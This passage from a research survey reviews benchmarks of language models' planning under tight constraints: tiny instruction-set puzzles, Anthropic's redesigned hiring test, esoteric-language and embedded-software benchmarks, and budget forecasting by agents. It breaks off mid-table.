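The programs in the last section could use everything a modern programming language offers, such as built-in sets and sorting. A machine with only a few basic operations lacks these, so the usual code won't run on it. If the machine also has very little memory, a long workaround won't fit. Solving a problem on such a machine looks like good evidence of planning. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the unfamiliar machine, the tight limit or both.

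### Adding with only subtraction

Some machines have only one kind of instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another. If the result is zero or less, the machine jumps to a stated point in the program. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction. With enough memory, such a machine can do any calculation an ordinary computer can, but even adding 3 and 4 takes some thought. Suppose the memory holds three numbers called Z, A and B.

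| Step | Z | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Subtract A from Z | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Subtract Z from B | −3 | 3 | 7 |

The second subtraction works as an addition because Z is negative by then. The jump makes no difference here, since the program can use the next instruction as the jump target.

These two steps also overwrite the original value of B and leave Z at −3 instead of 0. If the program goes on to add 5 and 1 in the same way, Z becomes −8 and the answer comes out as 9 instead of 6. To prevent this, the program has to subtract Z from itself before each new addition. To catch the problem, a programmer has to work out what each step leaves behind rather than just remember the two-step trick.

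*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tests language models on SIC-1, a puzzle game that simulates such a machine with 256 bytes of memory. The program and its data share this memory, each instruction takes three bytes, and three bytes have special uses, so no program can have more than 84 instructions. An addition that leaves both numbers intact takes seven instructions, or 21 bytes. Twelve copies would fill the memory, so a program that adds up 20 numbers can't repeat all seven instructions for each one. It could instead subtract all 20 numbers from Z and then subtract Z once from a result that starts at 0, or reuse the same few instructions in a loop.

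### A hiring test that models kept overtaking

Anthropic had to redesign one of its hiring tests twice because its own Claude models became too good at it. The test's designer, Tristan Hume, described the redesigns in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026. Most of the article concerns a machine that is unusual but not tiny. Hume turned to a tiny instruction set only after more realistic problems had stopped working as tests.

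Applicants had to speed up a program for a simulated accelerator, a chip designed for AI calculations. The score was the number of clock cycles the program took. The machine could carry out several operations in each cycle, some of them on whole groups of numbers, but only if applicants arranged the program's instructions to allow this. They also had to choose what to keep in a small, fast working memory.

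The first version, from early 2024, gave applicants four hours. About 1,000 people completed it over the next year and a half. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost all of them within the same four hours.

For the second version, Hume started the task at the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, this cut the starting program from 147,734 cycles to 18,532. Hume also added features to the machine, dropped a part of the task that Opus 4 had solved, and shortened the time limit to two hours. This version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour.

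### The supposed memory bottleneck

Opus 4.5 then concluded that the machine couldn't fetch data from memory any faster, and stopped. Hume says most people conclude the same. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it thought for a while and found a way round the problem. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best score any person had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4.

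Hume doesn't describe the bottleneck in detail, but an analysis of the public version of the test, *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, suggests what it may have been. In the test, 256 items move down a branching tree of numbers for 16 rounds. In every round, each item needs the number at its current position, which makes 256 × 16 = 4,096 lookups. The machine can load only two numbers per cycle, so the lookups alone take

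4,096 ÷ 2 = 2,048 cycles.

The minimum of 2,048 cycles applies only if the program looks up every number separately. An item can be in only one position at the first level of the tree, two at the second and four at the third. A program can load the numbers at those positions once, keep them, and use the results of earlier rounds to choose between them. Choosing from two numbers takes one operation, from four takes three, and from eight takes seven, so the method is worthwhile only near the top of the tree.

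The machine handles items in groups of eight, so there are 512 group lookups. This trick can usefully replace more than 280 of them. With 280 replaced, the remaining 232 need 1,856 loads, which take 928 cycles. The analysis confirms that a total below 1,000 cycles is possible.

If this was the bottleneck, the 2,048-cycle limit ruled out one method but not the task itself. Opus 4.5 made the same kind of mistake as a traveller who finds that every trip with the cheapest flight costs too much and concludes that no trip fits the budget. GPT-5.6 may have made a similar mistake when it refused trips that were possible.

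The hint revealed that a better solution existed, but not how to find it. So Opus 4.5 could find the trick, and had stopped because it believed there was no better solution. Without the hint, the test would have underestimated the model's ability. But this was a single informal session, and Hume doesn't describe a run with the same extra time and no hint, so the model might have found the trick anyway.

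### From a familiar problem to a strange one

Hume first tried to replace the test with another realistic problem, based on a difficult piece of work at Anthropic. Applicants had to rearrange a table of data so that its rows became columns, while avoiding "bank conflicts", delays that occur when several operations need the same part of memory at once. Opus 4.5 found a way to rearrange the whole calculation instead of the data, which Hume hadn't thought of. After Hume changed the problem to rule this out, the model failed to find the best solution at first, but succeeded when he gave it more time to think.

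Hume's explanation is that many engineers have struggled with this kind of problem, so the training data covers it well. That may explain how the model knew the tricks for bank conflicts. It less obviously explains the first solution, which Hume says the model reached by carefully analyzing the particular problem.

For the next attempt, Hume wanted something far from the training data and took inspiration from puzzle games by the studio Zachtronics. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, players write programs for several small chips that pass messages to one another. Each chip holds only about ten instructions and can store one or two numbers. With so little storage, a good solution may have to use the program's current position as memory. For example, a program with no room to record whether a light is on could have two loops, one for when the light is on and one for when it is off.

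The new hiring test has a set of such puzzles, each with a tiny instruction set, and rewards solutions that use the fewest instructions. Hume tested Opus 4.5 on one medium-hard puzzle, and it failed. Colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat the model. To get this result, Hume had to give up the test's resemblance to everyday work, and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have."

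The failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Hume reports one puzzle and no scores, and was looking for a puzzle that the model couldn't solve. The model had also failed the revised data problem until it got more time to think, and Hume doesn't say whether it got more time on this puzzle. The puzzle differed from the data problem in several ways at once, with strange instructions, very little room and a score based on length.

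Anthropic hasn't published results for newer models on these puzzles. Hume's post still called the new test "Claude-resistant" in September 2026, but Anthropic may not have updated the post.

### Later scores on the released test

Anthropic publicly released the original test, using the second version's machine, so people can compare newer models on it. The table combines Hume's figures with those in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes a public leaderboard. Lower figures are better. A "harness" here is software that lets a model keep working and use more computation on a problem.

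| Model | Cycles | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 2,164 | Many hours in a harness |
| GLM 5.2 (2026) | 1,990 | One 3-hour run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 1,790 | Casual session, about equal to the best person in 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,579 | 2 hours in a harness |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 1,548 | Many more than 2 hours in a harness |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,487 | 11.5 hours in a harness |
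| GLM 5.2 | 1,404 | 48 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 1,378 | One 3-hour run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,363 | Many hours in an improved harness |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 999 | One 4-hour run |

Opus 4 ended just above 2,048 cycles even after many hours, which fits the idea that it never got past the lookups. Opus 4.5 did get past them, and its score then depended heavily on how long it worked and with what software. It would have failed a limit of 1,500 cycles after two hours but met it after 11.5 hours.

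People could still beat Opus 4.5 when they had unlimited time. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) reports a 1,218-cycle solution from that February, and *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* describes a 1,158-cycle solution that ranked only 32nd on a public leaderboard. Fable 5 did better than both in four hours. But several people had published their methods by then, including the replacement for lookups, so a problem that was unusual in 2024 may have been familiar to Fable 5 from its training. Paradigm also warns that its model scores come from single runs that others may not be able to reproduce.

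### Five programming games

ISA-Bench, published in September 2026, tests small instruction sets more systematically. "ISA" stands for "instruction set architecture", the design of a machine's basic operations. Pola and colleagues built 92 tasks from five programming games and gave them to 14 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

Each prompt contains the full rules of the machine. The model writes a program, and software runs it and checks the output. If the program fails, the model receives feedback on what went wrong and can try again, up to five attempts in total. The best model, Google's Gemma-4 31B (2026), solved 23 tasks on the first attempt and 56 within five.

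| Game | What the model has to work with | Tasks | Gemma-4, first attempt | Gemma-4, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Resource Machine | 11 instructions, working on one value at a time | 36 | 18 | 32 |
| SIC-1 | One instruction and 256 bytes | 31 | 2 | 13 |
| BOX-256 | 13 instructions and 256 bytes that are also the screen | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| MHRD | One kind of logic gate, for designing circuits | 8 | 2 | 8 |
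| TIS-100 | 12 small processors with up to 15 instructions each | 7 | 1 | 3 |

The second-best model, Qwen3 32B (2025), solved 29 tasks within five attempts. Models that write out their reasoning solved 31.9% of the tasks on average, compared with 13.4% for models specialised in code, though the groups also differ in size and training.

No model solved any of the ten BOX-256 tasks, which ask for a program that draws a pattern, such as a checkerboard, on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels. The grid is also the machine's only memory, so the program's instructions appear in the picture as coloured dots. To leave the exact pattern, the program has to deal with those dots without destroying instructions it still needs. In principle this is a good test of planning, because each drawing step can damage the instructions for the next.

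### Most first attempts never ran

Most of the models' first attempts didn't test this because the software couldn't read them as programs. This happened in about three-quarters of first attempts across all five games, including 81% of those for BOX-256 and 89% for SIC-1.

About half of these unreadable answers broke the rules of the language, for example by using an instruction that doesn't exist. Another 11% had the wrong format, such as extra marks around the code. In the remaining 39%, the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens per response, so it never wrote a program. More than a quarter of all first attempts ended this way. In one published example, Gemma-4 made five attempts at the simplest BOX-256 pattern, a rectangular frame, without producing a program to run.

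Current models can use far more than 4,096 tokens on a single unfamiliar puzzle. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The strongest models, from 2026, sometimes wrote tens of thousands of tokens before a single reply. Many of their correct solutions arrived just before the time limit and would have failed under a slightly shorter one. ISA-Bench's cap is the same kind of internal budget, so it may hide some of the models' planning ability.

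The large gains from retries also suggest that many first failures were superficial. Phi-4-Reasoning (2025) solved one task without retries and 24 with them. The model probably didn't learn to plan between attempts, so it may mostly have corrected its syntax or reached an answer before the cap. But each retry is also another chance to guess well, and Pola and colleagues point out that their totals don't separate these explanations.

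Some tasks also require less invention than they appear to. The SIC-1 prompt already contains a method for adding two numbers, and the MHRD prompt explains how to build four of the eight required circuits. Pola and colleagues chose open models so that others could repeat and extend the work, but these models are far from the strongest available, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do.

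### Separate scores for the plan and the program

A model may know what to do but fail to write it in a strange language. To look for this, Pola and colleagues asked two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026), to judge the final attempt at every unsolved task. Each judge gave one score from 0 to 3 for the plan, meaning the strategy in the model's reasoning, and another for the implementation, meaning the program itself. Solved tasks automatically got 3 for both. The researchers then calculated

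reasoning-execution gap = plan score − implementation score.

Suppose a model explains the two subtractions that add A and B, but then writes an "ADD" instruction, which SIC-1 doesn't have. Its plan could score 3, but its implementation scores 0 because the program can't run, so the gap is 3. The table shows the average scores.

| Game | Plan (GPT-5.5) | Plan (Opus 4.8) | Implementation (GPT-5.5) | Implementation (Opus 4.8) |
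|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOX-256 | 1.44 | 2.83 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| SIC-1 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| Human Resource Machine | 2.07 | 2.79 | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| TIS-100 | 1.97 | 2.08 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| MHRD | 2.60 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.53 |

Both judges scored plans higher than implementations in every game, and both found the largest gap in BOX-256. But they disagreed about how good the plans were. Opus 4.8 gave the BOX-256 plans nearly full marks, while GPT-5.5 gave them about half. They also disagreed about which models had the larger gap. With MHRD excluded, GPT-5.5 found a larger gap in the code models than in the reasoning models (1.02 against 0.56), and Opus 4.8 found the reverse (0.90 against 1.83).

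The token cap also affects the gap. If a model reasons well but runs out of tokens before it can write the program, it can get 3 for its plan and 0 for its implementation.

The distinction between planning and coding errors is also hard to draw. Suppose a SIC-1 program doesn't reset Z between additions. A judge could reasonably call this a small coding error, since the strategy was right. But the mistake is a failure to work out how one step affects later ones, which is what planning means here. On a machine this small, much of the planning consists of such details, so a good plan score may only show that the model can describe the general idea.

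### Is it the strangeness or the tightness?

Hume's puzzles and ISA-Bench both combine an unfamiliar machine with tight resource limits, so it is unclear from either which of the two causes a failure. Unlike renamed planning problems, where only the names change, a new instruction set also changes which steps are possible and how many a solution needs.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliarity alone. It uses 80 ordinary programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and five obscure languages invented mostly for fun. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight single-symbol commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. Another, Befunge-98, arranges the program on a two-dimensional grid. The only limit on program length is a generous cap of 32,000 tokens per response.

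The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. GPT-5.4 (2026) got the highest score in the obscure languages, 11.2% in Befunge-98, even though it could run its program and correct it up to five times. When models answered directly, they solved only problems in the easiest of the four groups.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop largely to a lack of training data. They count at least 340 times as many public projects labelled Python as any of the obscure languages. But these languages are also hard by design. In Brainfuck, a simple task can need a long string of symbols, and one wrong symbol can break the program. So the drop of 89 percentage points shows the effect of an unfamiliar and awkward language when there is no tight limit on program size.

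Better tools removed most of this drop for the strongest models. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents a workspace where they could write files and test their programs any number of times. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) solved 86.9%.

These agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code rather than writing it directly. This let them name memory cells and reuse parts that worked. Nobody had told them to do this. When the researchers prohibited it, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

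Another of their experiments gives better evidence than the judges' scores about the difference between having a strategy and carrying it out. The researchers described the strategy in words to weaker models, then also gave them a Python library for generating programs. The library contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each model solved.

| Model (2025–2026) | No help | Strategy in words | Strategy and code library |
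|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Knowing the strategy made almost no difference. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini needed working parts to build with, and Haiku 4.5 could do little even with them.

A limit on program size could matter because generated code tends to be long. In one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed the tests. A limit of 5,000 bytes would have ruled out the program that worked. Opus might then have improved its generator to produce shorter code, or had to return to writing by hand, where it did much worse.

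Code golf, a hobby in which people compete to write the shortest program that works, provides some evidence of how pressure to write short code affects models in familiar languages. *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2026) compared nine models from 2025 with human players in Python and C++. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average percentile of 71, counting its best solution to each problem and scoring failures as zero. The pressure to be brief didn't prevent a fairly old model from competing with people. But code golf ranks programs by length rather than setting a hard limit, and Padwal didn't test the same problems without that pressure.

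So unfamiliar, awkward languages cause large losses, which the strongest agents can mostly recover with tools. The separate effect of a tight size limit is unknown. It could be measured by giving agents the same problems in Python and in Brainfuck, with a tight and a loose limit for each. If the shortest known program has 1,000 bytes, the limits could be 1,050 and 30,000 bytes. If performance dropped by a similar amount under the tighter limit in both languages, that would mean a tight limit causes trouble even in a familiar language. If it dropped only in Brainfuck, the limit would mainly be ruling out the longer programs that agents write to get around their unfamiliarity with the language.

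## What do embedded-software tests measure?

Most of the tiny machines in the last section exist only in games, but many everyday devices contain real ones. Embedded software runs on a small chip inside a device such as a thermostat or a pump, where it reads sensors and controls moving parts, heaters or lights. The chip has a fixed amount of memory, and the program often has to react within a fixed time. Embedded software therefore seems ideal for testing language models under hard limits, but the published tests so far mostly measure whether a device behaves correctly and provide little evidence of what models do when memory or time runs short.

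### When the readings fill the memory

These small chips are called microcontrollers. According to *Autopilots Need Parachutes* (Morabito and Wu, 2026), a typical one has between 2 and 512 kilobytes of working memory, while the processors in small computers have at least 512 megabytes. A microcontroller also has some permanent storage, usually flash memory, for the program.

Suppose a chip has 2,048 bytes of working memory and has to report the average of the last 512 temperature readings. The usual method is to store the readings, add them up and divide by 512. If each reading takes four bytes, they need

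512 × 4 = 2,048 bytes.

The readings fill the memory completely and leave no room for their total. The same program would run without trouble on a laptop.

Keeping only a running total doesn't solve the problem, because the program has to subtract the oldest reading when a new one arrives, so it must have stored that reading. The table, which omits a few bytes for counters, shows some methods that do fit.

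| What the program stores | Memory | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 512 readings of two bytes each, and their total | 1,028 bytes | Works only if the readings fit in two bytes |
| Totals for the last 16 groups of 32 readings, and for the group in progress | 68 bytes | New average only after every 32 readings |
| One total, which starts again from zero after 512 readings | 4 bytes | New average only after every 512 readings |

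The best way to save memory depends on the device. A weather station could wait for 512 readings, but a heater might overheat in that time. A model therefore has to work out how each option would affect the device, which is planning in the sense used here.

Deadlines also differ from the time limits for ordinary programs, because a controller has to react in time on every occasion, while a contest program only has to finish one run in time. If a machine must stop within 10 milliseconds, a controller that occasionally takes 15 misses the deadline, even if it averages 2.

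### Five controllers in a simulator

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on five control tasks for a simulated ESP32, a common microcontroller. The agent writes each program from a plain-English description. Another program simulates the equipment, such as a water tank, and sends sensor readings to the agent's program. The agent's program replies with commands such as "pump on", which affect the next readings. Hidden tests then check the behaviour, and the agent has to pass all of them.

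In the easiest task, the program turns a pump on when the water level is below 30 and off when it is above 80. In between, it leaves the pump as it is. It must also turn the pump off if a reading is garbled or the last reading is more than 1,000 milliseconds old. Here is an invented example in which the sensor stops working.

| Time | Latest reading | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 25, just arrived | Turn the pump on |
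| 400 ms | 50, just arrived | Leave it on |
| 1,300 ms | 50, now 900 ms old | Leave it on |
| 1,401 ms | 50, now 1,001 ms old | Turn it off |

A program that acts only when a reading arrives gets the first three rows right. It fails the last row because no reading arrives, so the pump keeps running. To pass that row, the program must also check the clock between readings.

The other tasks involve a heated chamber, a pressure vessel with a door, a tank that the program must fill and heat, and a filter tank. The chamber keeps warming after the heater turns off, so a program that waits for the upper threshold of 52 degrees may overshoot the absolute limit of 56. The solution is to turn the heater off early if the temperature is between 50 and 52 degrees and rising. This takes foresight, but the description already tells the agent to do it.

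The filter tank is the hardest task. The program has to get three clear readings in a row, let the water settle for at least 400 milliseconds, and then open the drain. If a disturbance occurs while the water is settling or draining, the program has to start filtering again from the beginning.

The hidden tests enforce these timing rules, but neither rule makes computing time scarce. The 400 milliseconds are a minimum wait, and a chip that runs at millions of cycles a second can easily detect when 1,000 milliseconds have passed, so the tests catch programs that ignore the clock rather than slow ones. The benchmark also adds no limits on memory, storage or energy.

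### First attempts and repairs

García-Carrasco and colleagues gave the agents four levels of help:

- one attempt, with no tools for testing the program
- tools for testing the program, but no feedback from the hidden tests
- repeated attempts, with only "pass" or "fail" after each one
- repeated attempts, with details of what went wrong.

Seven models from 2026 tried each of the five tasks three times at each of the four levels, for a total of 420 runs. Each run could last up to an hour. The table shows how many of its 15 runs each model passed at each level.

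| Model | One blind attempt | Own tests | Pass or fail | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

GPT-5.4 passed 13 runs without a chance to correct its work, so its success doesn't depend on trial and error. The other models seem to benefit more from being told about their mistakes than from looking for them themselves. Letting the models test their own programs added only two passes to the total, while detailed feedback added 19.

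One likely reason is that a model's tests cover only the problems it identifies. If its program doesn't check the clock, its tests may also leave out the case where the sensor stops responding. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn about this kind of false reassurance.

Detailed feedback from the hidden tests shows the model the consequences of its choices, so it only has to revise them. Qwen3.5 35B's rise from 4 passes to 10 suggests that it could often repair a program but had trouble finding the fault. The checker in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* similarly found mistakes for the model. Passing on the first attempt, without feedback, is therefore better evidence of planning than passing after several repairs.

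Fifteen runs are too few to measure success rates precisely. GPT-5.4's 14 passes when it tested its own work are compatible with a true success rate from 70% to 99%, and Qwen3.5 35B's four passes are compatible with 11% to 52%. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, for a model that starts at 20% or 30%, the study could reliably detect only a change of at least about 49 percentage points. Qwen3.5 35B's 40-point rise is the largest improvement in the table, but it could partly be luck. The 15 runs also cover only five different tasks, so they are an even weaker guide to results on new ones. The difference between GPT-5.4 and the smallest models, however, is much too large to be chance.

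The Qwen models also ran with written reasoning turned off. Written reasoning greatly improved many models' scores on trip planning and puzzles, so the Qwen models' blind attempts may understate what they can do.

Some models also used far more tokens than others. When the models tested their own work, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.42 million tokens per run, GPT-5.4 mini about 1 million and Qwen3.5 27B 6.9 million. Qwen3.5 2B used 77 million without submitting a single program. A cap of 2 million tokens would probably have put GPT-5.4 mini ahead of Qwen3.5 27B.

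Even GPT-5.4's blind passes don't show how much it planned, because thermostats and pump controllers are common programming exercises and a model may have seen many similar programs. The filter tank is probably less familiar. When the models tested their own work, only GPT-5.4 passed the filter tank task, in two of three runs.

### Remembering a table and adapting it

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer view of pattern matching. It tested ten models from early 2025 or before on 126 small electronics tasks in an online simulator. In one version, the model writes a program for wiring it is given, and in another it also designs the wiring. DeepSeek R1 had the best scores, 55.6% and 50.0%, though the smaller reasoning model QwQ tied it in the second version.

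Many of the tasks use a seven-segment display, which forms each digit by lighting some of seven bars. Programs for these displays usually contain a table with a code for each digit. On some displays a 1 in the code lights a bar, and on others a 0 does, so the programmer may have to flip every bit in the table. For example, the code for the digit 1 changes from 00000110 to 11111001.

DeepSeek-V3 included such a table in 42 of 45 programs but correctly adapted it to the display in only seven, and three programs passed. It evidently reproduced the table from memory but rarely worked out what the codes would do on this display. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model made from V3, 20 of the 45 programs passed.

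R1 used an average of about 4,400 tokens per task to work out the codes for the digits. Xu and colleagues consider this an unnecessary detour, and it often led to errors, but we would also expect it from a model that works out consequences instead of copying a familiar answer. When the researchers gave R1 some simple programs that V3 had written, its overall score rose from 55.6% to 65.1%, so remembered code seems to help most when the model can also adapt it.

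Another experiment shows that feedback helps with some kinds of mistakes more than others. R1 had to move projects from an Arduino board to an ESP32, and 43 of its 126 programs had syntax errors. After the researchers sent the error messages back once, only four programs still had syntax errors, but the number of programs that passed rose only from 27 to 35. The messages can identify a function that doesn't exist, but they can't show that a display has the wrong digit on it.

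The tests have no tight deadlines. Every state they check lasts at least two seconds, so that network delays don't affect the result. Shorter times can still matter inside a program. In one task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that counted a button press and then ignored the button for 150 milliseconds. If someone holds the button for 200 milliseconds, the program counts two presses. It should wait until the person releases the button. This is another mistake about what happens next rather than how fast the program runs.

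### Drawing a state machine and coding it

Engineers often describe a controller as a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. The filter tank's states are filtering, settling, draining and finished. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 80 state machines from open-source projects and asked six models to draw a diagram from written requirements, and to write code from either the requirements or a diagram.

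Gemini 3.1 Pro's diagrams included 72% of the correct states and 66% of the correct transitions, but the code it wrote from the requirements scored 0.44 out of 1, and the code it wrote from a diagram scored 0.42. The researchers conclude that models understand the structure of a state machine better than they implement it.

The diagram scores count correct parts, while the code scores measure how closely a program resembles the original. The researchers didn't run the code, so a working program can get a low score if it does the same job in a different way.

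Comparing code with code is fairer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.71 on ordinary functions by the same measure, and all six models scored lower on state machines than on these functions. The scores may be lower because state machines are harder to code, but also because there may be more ways to write them.

The mistakes are more informative. In 19 of 50 incorrect answers, the model didn't follow the project's own conventions, for example by calling a function that the project doesn't have, which mostly shows a lack of knowledge about the project. In 16, the model checked a condition at the wrong point. For example, when one device's connection timer ran out, the code should have done a factory reset if this was the first connection, and otherwise just recorded a warning. The model's version moved to the "disconnected" state before checking whether this was the first connection. It had all the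 right steps in the wrong order, which looks more like a planning error.

The researchers give limited resources and real-time requirements as reasons why embedded software needs its own tests, but none of their scores measures either. The models also translated code between operating systems. The researchers did run the translated programs, but they checked the results, not the speed or memory use.

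### Counting what a design uses

One benchmark, *ResBench* (Guo and Zhao, 2025), does measure the use of a scarce resource, but in circuit design rather than software. The circuits are for FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure to form different circuits. Each FPGA has a fixed number of lookup tables, its basic building blocks. *ResBench* gave nine older models, including GPT-4 and o1-mini, 56 design problems. Each model produced 15 designs per problem, and the researchers recorded how many lookup tables its smallest correct design used.

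One problem asks for a circuit that calculates (*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)². Some algebra makes this much simpler:

(*a*² + 2*ab* + *b*²) − (*a*² − 2*ab* + *b*²) = 4*ab*.

A circuit that followed the original formula used 213 lookup tables. GPT-4 simplified the formula first, and its design used none, because one of the chip's built-in multipliers did the work. (This isn't quite free, since a chip also has a limited number of multipliers.)

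ResBench has no size limit, but the published counts show how one would change the results. Eight of the nine models found a correct design for this problem. Six would pass with a limit of 100 lookup tables, and five would pass with a limit of 20. Lowering the limit from 100 to 20 would exclude o1-mini, which did best overall. It had the smallest design, or tied for the smallest, on 19 of the 28 problems where the models' results differed.

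A small design doesn't show that a model was trying to save space. As Guo and Zhao describe them, the problems specify what the circuit should do but not how large it can be. A model may produce a small design only because it simplifies formulas out of habit.

### Real boards

A real board enforces a memory limit automatically, because a program that is too large won't fit. Morabito and Wu had models write programs that recognise fruit with a colour sensor on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE, a small microcontroller board. The prompts stated how much memory and storage the board had. If a program failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

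GPT-4o, from 2024, produced a working program for the board in roughly a third of its runs. The smaller open model Phi-4 did so in 3%. On two larger boards with 4 gigabytes of memory each, Phi-4 succeeded in 60% of its runs on one and 100% on the other.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Arduino's small memory, because the larger boards also ran Python instead of C++ and had a different task, finding objects in a video. The researchers describe Arduino failures such as missing libraries, misused functions and data in the wrong shape, but they don't mention programs that ran out of memory.

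The two larger boards, an ordinary Raspberry Pi and a Google Coral, make a better comparison because they had the same amount of memory and the same task. Most of the models did better on the Coral, even though it needs special code for its AI accelerator. Morabito and Wu point out that published Coral programs nearly all follow the same few templates, while there are many ways to write the Raspberry Pi version. They suspect that models rely on completing familiar patterns. If so, a model may do well on a machine with strict requirements simply because the code for it is predictable.

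Trial and error on real hardware can work well. *AutoEmbed*, a system by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), repeatedly compiles a program, loads it onto a board and corrects it. It completed 86.5% of more than 350 tasks, but this score doesn't show how it handles tight memory or deadlines.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Embedded Systems Programming in Microcontroller-Driven IoT Applications* (2026) tested 27 models on a real ESP32. Its introduction stresses limited memory and precise timing, but the two expert judges scored working code, instructions, output and creativity, so the results don't show whether models plan around resource limits either.

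### Which limits affect the score?

The table compares the main tests. None of them scores energy use.

| Test | Where the result runs | Memory or chip space | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Simulated ESP32 | No added cap | Enforced, but doesn't require fast code |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated boards | No added cap | No tight deadlines |
| Huang and colleagues (*RealEmbedBench*) | Only translated code runs | Only a motivation | Only a motivation |
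| Guo and Zhao | Simulated circuits | Measured but not capped | Not scored |
| Morabito and Wu | Real boards | Set by the board, not varied | Not scored |

*Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025) comes closer to testing whether programs meet deadlines. It describes running programs written by models such as GPT-4 on an emulated system that reproduces interruptions, competing tasks and deadlines. But an emulator may not match the timing of a real chip.

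Engineers already have stricter ways to enforce both kinds of limit, though they developed them for other purposes. Memory is the easier of the two to limit. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026), a paper on software with mathematical proofs of correctness, tests which programs fit within 50 kibibytes of working memory and 256 kibibytes of flash (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes).

Deadlines are harder to check because a program that meets its deadline in every test may still miss it with another input. A worst-case analyser therefore calculates an upper bound on running time from the finished program. *LLTA* (2026) compares one such tool's bounds with measurements on two real boards. Whenever the tool reported a bound as sound, the measured time stayed within it. On one board the tool marked eight bounds as unsound, and the programs exceeded five of them. Each program ran with only one input, so these measurements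 can't prove that the other bounds always hold.

With tools like these, the averaging task from the start of this section could become a paired test. Storing every reading in four bytes works with 4,096 bytes of memory but not with 2,048. A deadline could separate two other methods. If the program has time for only about 100 steps after each reading, it can't add up all 512 numbers again, but it can update a running total by subtracting the oldest reading and adding the new one, then divide.

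## Do agents keep track of the money, time and tokens they have left?

Suppose an agent has 20 dollars for paid database searches and four facts to find. Each search costs 4 dollars, so it plans to spend 16. The first search finds nothing useful, and the agent repeats it with different wording. It has now spent 8 dollars and needs at least 12 more for the other three facts, which is all it has left. If the second fact also takes two searches, the agent will have 4 dollars left and two facts to find.

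A traveller can add up the cost of a trip before booking anything, but this agent learns the real cost only as it goes along. A good first plan isn't enough, so after every search the agent has to check that

spent so far + forecast for the rest ≤ limit.

After the first repeated search, the check shows that the agent can't afford another. The agent could then switch to a cheaper source while it still has 12 dollars.

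### Forecasts from recorded runs

In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested whether five models from 2025 and 2026 can make this kind of forecast. The four tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching, bugs in real software, and the warehouse with its limits on money, weeks and storage space.

A model does the task with no budget limit while the software records every turn and the resources it used. The researchers then replay the recording to the same model, showing it the first turn, then the first two, and so on, with a summary of what it had used by that point. Each time, the model either gives a range for the resources it still needs or answers "impossible". Because the model makes its forecasts afterwards, the tokens it uses for them don't count towards the task's total.

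If the recorded run succeeded and the range contains the true remaining cost, the forecast scores

1 − (top of range − bottom of range) ÷ true remaining cost,

with a minimum of zero. Suppose a successful run needed 1,000 more tokens.

| Forecast | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
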